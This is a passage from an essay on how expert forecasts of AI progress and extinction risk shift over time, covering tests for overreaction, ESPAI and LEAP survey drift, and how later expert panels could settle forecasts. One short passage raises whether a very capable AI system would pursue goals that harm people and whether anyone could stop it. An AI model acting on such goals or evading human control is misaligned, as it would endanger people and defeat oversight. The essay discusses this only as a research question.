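which is what she says today. If she expected next year's forecast to average 40%, she would already have a reason to say 40%. So a well-informed forecaster often changes her mind but can't tell in advance which way. If outsiders can reliably predict her next revision, she has been ignoring something that they know.

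The same example gives a rough test of proportion. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. In the example, the forecast moves by 0.2 either way, and the square of that is 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.21 and ends at either 0.25 or 0.09, an average of 0.17, so on average it also falls by 0.04.

These two numbers match for any forecaster who uses information properly, though only on average. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turned this into a test for overreaction. Over the whole life of a forecast, the squared changes should add up, on average, to the initial uncertainty.

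Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents' average chance of HLMI by 2047 rose from roughly 37% to 50%. The square of that change is about 0.017, and the starting uncertainty was about 0.233, so the move used up 7% of the expected lifetime total. It happened during about 5% of the time between the first survey and 2047. By this measure, the famous thirteen-year drop was slightly brisk and not obviously an overreaction. (The test is lenient here, because averaging many people hides movements that cancel out.)

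Some other forecasts look much worse. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a technology writer, on a betting market about whether somebody would settle P versus NP, a central problem in computer science, before 2028. After the Riemann proof, the price went from 5% to over 50% within about a week. The square of that change is at least 0.2. That is more than four times what all the squared changes in a forecast starting at 5% should add up to, on average, over its lifetime. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but also thought 5% had been too low.

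Metaculus's forecast date for AGI also seems to have moved more than the news warranted. Over eight months in 2022 and 2023, it went from 2036 to 2043 and then to about 2033. Most of these forecasters are not AI researchers, but the examples show what fashion or noise can look like when people record their opinions often enough.

### Slow learning, fresh surprises or herding

Three processes could have shortened experts' timelines since 2022. Experts may still be absorbing evidence from language models that is several years old. They may be reacting sensibly to a series of new surprises. Or they may be herding, moving towards what other people appear to think.

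Some evidence suggests that experts learn slowly. If they adjust too little after each error, their next error should be in the same direction, as happened with the software and exam benchmarks in 2022, late 2025 and spring 2026. Anyone who knew the tournament results could have guessed that the LEAP coding forecast would be too low.

Some of the surprises were understandable. The Navier–Stokes solution surprised even a researcher at the company that produced it, so survey respondents can't be blamed for failing to predict it. But after several surprises in the same direction, people should expect more of them, and those who don't are learning slowly.

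ESPAI shows little sign of opinions becoming more alike, as they should if experts were copying one another. The answers still ranged over decades in 2023, and many respondents seemed unaware of how far apart they were, which would make a consensus hard to copy. They could still have been influenced by a general feeling that "everything is moving faster now", with each moving a different initial forecast earlier.

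ESPAI can't settle this, because there have been too few rounds. Suppose that each revision were equally likely to go either way. The chance that k revisions in a row would all go in the same direction is

2 × (1/2)ᵏ

Three survey rounds with published HLMI dates give two revisions, both towards earlier dates. Two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance. If the 2024 date was also earlier, as the title of that report suggests, the chance of all three revisions going in the same direction is 25%. Getting below 5% would take six revisions in the same direction, and so seven surveys. Even then, a run of earlier dates could come from a real run of good results. More frequent surveys would help, especially if respondents also predicted their answers to the next one.

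### The case for fashion

People were predicting human-level AI long before anyone surveyed the field, and their record is discouraging. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

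Several recent forecasts fall between 20 and 24 years. In 2023, the median ESPAI respondent who answered in years gave HLMI an even chance in 20 years. The ESPAI average was 24 years that autumn, and LEAP's date for AGI was also 24 years away in spring 2026. The definitions and the people were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It may also reflect a habit of answering "in about 20 years", which is soon enough to be exciting and late enough that nobody will check. However, the ESPAI average was 45 years in 2016, so experts have not always given that answer.

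Forecasts based on judgement also agree with one another more than explicit models do. In a review that Grace and colleagues cite, Metaculus, a group of skilled forecasters and two specialists gave 50% dates ranging from 2039 to 2060, while the models' dates ranged from 2052 to beyond 3000. Grace and colleagues suggest that the people using judgement may have rejected the models' methods or given more weight to recent progress. They may also have read one another's forecasts, in which case agreement between surveys and forecasting sites would be weaker confirmation than Sarma and colleagues take it to be.

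Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011) asked 144 students to make repeated estimates of facts about Switzerland, such as its population density. Students who could see the others' answers gave increasingly similar estimates and grew more confident, but they did not become more accurate as a group.

Influence isn't always harmful. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that it improved a group's average estimate when everybody had a similar number of contacts. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group drifted towards that person's view, whether or not it was right. AI research may be closer to this second case, because everyone in the field hears a few people, such as Hinton and Bengio. But the comparison may be limited, because estimating population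 density takes a minute and has a known answer, and AI researchers have years of their own experience to draw on.

The mismatch between researchers' predicted dates for HLMI and for individual tasks is stronger evidence that expert opinion followed fashion, because it comes from the researchers' own answers. In 2023 the predicted date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the dates for individual tasks moved by an average of one year. Respondents also expected HLMI to arrive before AI could solve the unsolved mathematics problem, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do that one. These answers look more like an updated general impression than a careful review of what AI can do.

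In this case, however, the general forecast was closer than the specific one, though both were far too late. The 2047 date for HLMI implied that machines would do the mathematics by 2047 at the latest, but respondents asked about the mathematics directly gave a later date. So an HLMI date can move with the mood of the field and still contain information that respondents leave out when they consider one task at a time.

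### The case for evidence

The progress itself is easy to document. During 2025, the best score on OSWorld roughly tripled and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 24% to 40.7%. Scores may exaggerate what the models can do, because AI companies can train them to do well on particular benchmarks, but revenue growth is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' annualised revenue grew almost fivefold that year, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion.

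Later events also fit the 2023 revision, in which researchers moved their dates earlier. AI went on to exceed most recorded expectations for software and mathematics. A forecast that merely followed fashion could be right by luck, but there would usually be no reason to expect it. In AI's past booms, the dates optimists had predicted passed without the machines arriving.

The 2023 survey's forecasts for nearer-term tasks have held up too, though if anything researchers had brought their dates forward too little. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a website that handles payments "without more input from humans", and coding agents could arguably do this by 2025. They expected AI to find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software by 2033. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, found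 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code and produced patches for 11.

So the experts are better described as slow to follow the evidence than as followers of fashion, at least for work done on a computer. But HLMI also includes physical work, such as folding laundry, wiring houses and operating on patients, and the 2016 forecasts for robots were too early. If robots keep lagging behind, the 2047 forecast for HLMI could still be too early, even though researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late.

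### Extinction estimates have almost nothing to be scored against

Everything so far concerns capabilities. None of it tests the 5% that the median researcher gives to an extremely bad outcome.

People can check a timeline forecast against smaller events along the way, and a forecaster who is wrong about all of them loses credibility. Extinction estimates allow very few such checks. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the estimate, and until then, survival is consistent with nearly every estimate. One forecaster might give extinction from AI a 5% chance over the next century, and another might give it 50%. If each spreads the risk evenly over time, the first expects humanity to survive the next three years with probability 99.8%, and the second with probability 97.9%. Three years of survival should therefore shift the odds between them by about 2% toward the first. If both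 think the danger comes mostly after HLMI, the shift is smaller still.

Forecasters can be scored on warning signs instead. Participants in the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they had underestimated how much a model could help people without expertise. But the rating was the company's own judgement about one kind of misuse, and a "high" rating is many steps away from human extinction. OpenAI also dropped its category for persuasion partway through the year, so one of the four risk questions could not be scored.

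Skill at one kind of forecast also doesn't automatically carry over to the other. Three-quarters of the participants in that survey gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and as a group they forecast benchmark scores well. Their record is a reason to listen to them about next year's benchmark scores. Whether a very capable system would pursue goals that harm people, and whether anyone could stop it, are separate questions that a researcher could get wrong even after predicting every date correctly.

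Fashion could affect estimates of extinction risk more than timelines, because there are fewer events to check them against. It could also keep those estimates from changing. A median that stays at 5% through three surveys might reflect a stable judgement, or it might be the number people in the field have learned to give.

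## What does the drift mean for forecasts that future experts are to judge?

A forecasting tournament scores people against outcomes, but some outcomes in AI may be decades away, and people may never agree on whether others have happened. Organisers can instead ask forecasters what a later group of experts will say, then score the forecasts against those experts' answers. These expert-resolved questions get a definite answer, so organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy. But the answer is an opinion, so anything that makes expert opinion drift can change it.

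LEAP has several such questions. Its AGI question is about when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert's answer was 2050. Another is about what percentage of them will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe two more, about which weaknesses of AI panellists will call serious in 2030 and which barriers they will blame for slow adoption. The institute uses public data where it can and the panel where there is none.

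### Who votes, what they think and how they read the question

Anyone who forecasts the 2030 vote has to guess how AI will develop, who will vote, what the voters will think by then, and how they will interpret the question.

Under the scenario question's rule about who votes, the institute would recruit a substitute panel if LEAP changed significantly or was no longer available. The substitute would have the mix of professions that the rule lists for LEAP. It may well be necessary, because Murphy and colleagues planned monthly surveys for only three years from late 2025. But the listed mix doesn't match that of the people who answered, or the weights that the institute uses in its results.

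| | Mix in the question's rule | Experts who answered in the first three surveys | Weights in the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Economics | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Industry | 15% | 22% | 25% |
| Policy | 35% | 35% | 25% |

If half of the computer scientists and a fifth of everyone else chose "rapid", the result would be 32% with the mix of professions set by the rule and 27% with the mix that actually answered. The professions have mostly agreed so far, so this discrepancy may not matter much, but it will if they disagree in 2030.

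The AGI question extends much further, to 2100. The experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average, so they will be about 62 in 2050, the median date. Most of the people who would vote after that are now children or not yet born.

Experts' future opinions are hard to predict even over short periods. In the summer of 2022, a sensible forecast of the HLMI date that ESPAI respondents would give fourteen months later was about 2060. That forecast would have been thirteen years too late, and knowing the true date of HLMI wouldn't have improved it.

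Panellists may also interpret the scenarios differently. The "rapid progress" scenario includes AI that writes prize-winning novels, shortens years of research to weeks or months, and controls robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. If AI in 2030 can do the research but not the plumbing, one panellist could choose "rapid" and another "moderate", even if they agree about everything AI can do.

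### A majority that changes without anybody changing their mind

Suppose that a panel votes on whether AGI exists. Group A makes up 60% of the experts, and 30% of it says yes. Group B makes up the other 40%, and 70% of it says yes. The total is

0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 70% = 46%

Ten years later the two groups have swapped shares, because B's part of the field has grown faster. Each group votes as before, and the total is

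0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 70% = 54%

A forecast of the percentage would be off by eight points, which is tolerable. But the answer to whether a majority agrees would change from no to yes, even though no one had changed their mind.

With these opinions, the yes vote passes 50% exactly when group B makes up more than half of the panel. A forecaster who knew both groups well would only have to forecast who would be recruited. If she thought group B was as likely as not to become the majority, she would give a 50% chance of a yes vote, and readers would mistake her uncertainty about recruitment for uncertainty about AI.

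The organisers can't tell from the total change alone whether the mix of experts or their opinions changed. To find out, they would have to split that change by group, as with the ESPAI results.

Weighting the responses can also turn a majority into a minority. In LEAP's first survey, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and weighting reduced their share to 12%. If 80% of the experts with those ties and 40% of the others said that AGI existed, the total would be 51% unweighted and 45% weighted. The rule for the scenario question doesn't specify whether the count that settles it will be weighted.

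### The dispute over the 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panellists to predict how panellists would vote on which scenario was closest to reality by 2030. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". In November 2025, the institute reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that "rapid" would be the closest scenario, though the panellists had not given the probability of a scenario.

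Bouchard spotted the problem and compared it to an election forecast. If a candidate is forecast to get 55% of the vote, their chance of winning isn't 55% and could easily be 80% or 90%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal raised the argument with the institute and set it out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025).

Let p be the chance a panellist gives to rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The vote that the panellist should expect, on average, is

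V = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and sets a at 90% and b at 20%, should answer 36% (figures adapted from titotal's example). The same formula can also be solved for the belief behind an answer of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
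| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The institute's original sentence is right only in the first row, where everyone on the panel recognises rapid progress if it happens and no one reports it otherwise. That much agreement is unlikely, because people already disagreed in 2025 about whether AI had reached the "slow" scenario.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, and few people work out how in the middle of a survey. The institute penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible votes, here 36%. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the vote in the more likely case.

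Many panellists probably answered an easier question than the one they were asked. The scenario question was three and a half pages long, and titotal points out that nothing at the end reminded people what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted on a forum that he had misunderstood the question.

The institute accepted the criticism. By 2 December 2025, it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose "rapid". The new wording matches the question, but we still can't tell what the respondents meant. If half of them gave a probability and half predicted the panel's vote, neither wording describes their average.

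Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the report, defended the format to titotal. He argued that some people will say progress is rapid whatever happens, and that asking them to predict their colleagues' verdict gives them a reason to set that view aside. He also said that the report's main findings had plenty of other support, which titotal accepted. But a single answer still mixes a panellist's view of AI with their view of the panel. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the panel's most likely verdict and the share of its members who would recognise rapid progress if it came. This would take more of the panellists' time, but it would have prevented the mistake.

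### When later experts are good judges

The best reason to let later experts judge forecasts is that they have seen more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) bases a payment rule on this idea. People make forecasts one after another, and the market has some chance of closing after each one. When it closes, nearly everybody is paid according to how close their forecast was to the final one. The last person has seen all the earlier forecasts, so their answer can stand in for the truth.

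Such a rule can reward honesty if a later judge starts from the forecaster's view and moves only because of new evidence. A good forecaster can't predict which way that evidence will move the judge, just as she can't predict the direction of her own next revision. The judge's answer will on average equal her current one, so her best prediction of it is what she believes. But if she expects newcomers to raise the judges' average by eight points, as in the swap, her best prediction is eight points higher than her belief, and the rule rewards her for reporting that instead.

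The general idea has some experimental support. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some people to predict other forecasters' answers and others to predict outcomes that could be checked. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising but leaves open whether the method would work as well in other settings. A vote in 2050 is a very different setting, because the voters won't be the forecaster's contemporaries.

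Some of the drift also reflects learning, probably including at least part of the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Anyone choosing experts to judge what AI can do should prefer the researchers of 2023 to those of 2022, even though the two groups disagree.

This defence works best when everybody can see the outcome and the terms keep their meaning. In 2025, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 60% by 2040. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do that kind of creative work at all. A later judge can read the proofs of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results from autumn 2026, and so clearly knows more than the panel did.

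Even so, the answer for 2027 could be no after a solution has been published, because a yes needs a credible report of the solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many sceptical panellists thought this nearly ruled out a yes by 2027. But the question requires only a report, which Clay could issue before awarding a prize.

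Five mathematicians would also have to vote on whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The last condition depends on what would have happened without AI, so specialists could disagree even after reading every line. With only five voters, the result would also depend on who was chosen. If 60% of specialists would vote yes, five chosen at random would reach a yes majority only 68% of the time.

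Some risks also have visible outcomes. In a survey that ended in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Judges in 2051 will be able to count the deaths, though they may disagree about whether AI drove a particular disaster.

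The defence is much weaker for a risk that has neither happened nor been ruled out, such as extinction. Experts in 2050 may understand AI systems far better than today's experts, which would be a good reason to listen to them. But if they put the remaining risk at 1%, nobody will be able to check whether that is because they have learned something or just got used to living with AI. Someone who predicted in 2016 that the median ESPAI respondent would still say 5% in 2022 and 2023 would have been right both times, whatever the true risk is.

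*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes supplementing ordinary scoring on such topics with a measure of how well people predict one another's judgements. The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk collected the necessary data. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

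A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, those with low estimates will predict the group well without understanding anybody's arguments, and those with high estimates will predict it badly. The same pattern would appear whether the true risk was 0.1% or 30%.

Picking judges by their record on shorter-term questions doesn't solve this yet. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to people who do well, but they say that extending this to distant questions is an open problem. Murphy and colleagues cite a later analysis of the 2022 tournament that found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about the long term, so the accurate forecasters were not all on one side of that argument.

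### Safeguards and their costs

The institute could ask the same people every time, which would remove the swap problem, but people leave. In LEAP, the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third. If a tenth of those remaining left each year, the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and spring 2026 would shrink to about 21 by 2050. A fixed panel also excludes anyone who enters the field later, including the people who build whatever the panel is judging.

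A fixed sampling rule, such as ESPAI's practice of inviting researchers who published at named venues the year before, avoids the shortage of voters. But the field it samples changes, and naming particular conferences will stop making sense if researchers start publishing elsewhere.

Organisers can instead let the panel change and weight the answers to match the original mix of experts. LEAP already uses a method called raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the weighted sample matches its targets. In the first survey, this about doubled the weight of people from top AI labs, raising their share from 8% to 16%. Raking has had little effect on LEAP's results. For experts, the typical change in a median forecast was zero, and the largest was 0.38 of a standard deviation.

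Over decades, weighting would become riskier. If a profession that should have a quarter of the vote supplied only five of 100 respondents, each of the five would count five times. The organisers can weight only by traits they have recorded, and they would have no target share for a specialty that didn't exist in 2025. In the swap example, weighting restores the original 46% and the answer stays no. That is correct if group B grew because its work became fashionable, but if it grew because researchers moved towards the work that was succeeding, weighting discards some of what the field has learned.

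Fixed wording with a written definition protects against a different kind of drift, in which the standard rises as people get used to better machines. LEAP's detailed definition of AGI is an example. But long definitions are tiring, as the scenario question showed, and people can still interpret careful wording differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

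Each time panellists forecast the later vote, it would be useful to also ask them which scenario best matches AI today. A forecast of 23% for "rapid" means something quite different if 10% already choose that scenario than if nobody does. The institute tested versions of the question that included a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey can make people answer less carefully.

Organisers can also report returning and new experts separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for people who stayed on the panel when it repeated its question about AI's effect on society. In the swap example, suppose half of the later voters had voted before and still had the original mix of groups. They would vote 46% yes. To produce the swap, the newcomers would have to be 80% group B, and they would vote 62% yes. Readers could see from the two figures that the new majority came from the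 newcomers.

Reporting the returning experts' and newcomers' answers separately is the most attractive safeguard because it discards nobody's answer. Its main drawbacks are that the organisers would have to keep track of people for decades and that splitting the sample makes each result less precise. The margin of error is about five points with 340 voters, but between seven and eight with 170 in each half. The organisers would also have to announce in advance whether the returning experts, the newcomers or the whole panel will settle the question, because forecasters who are paid for accuracy need a single answer.
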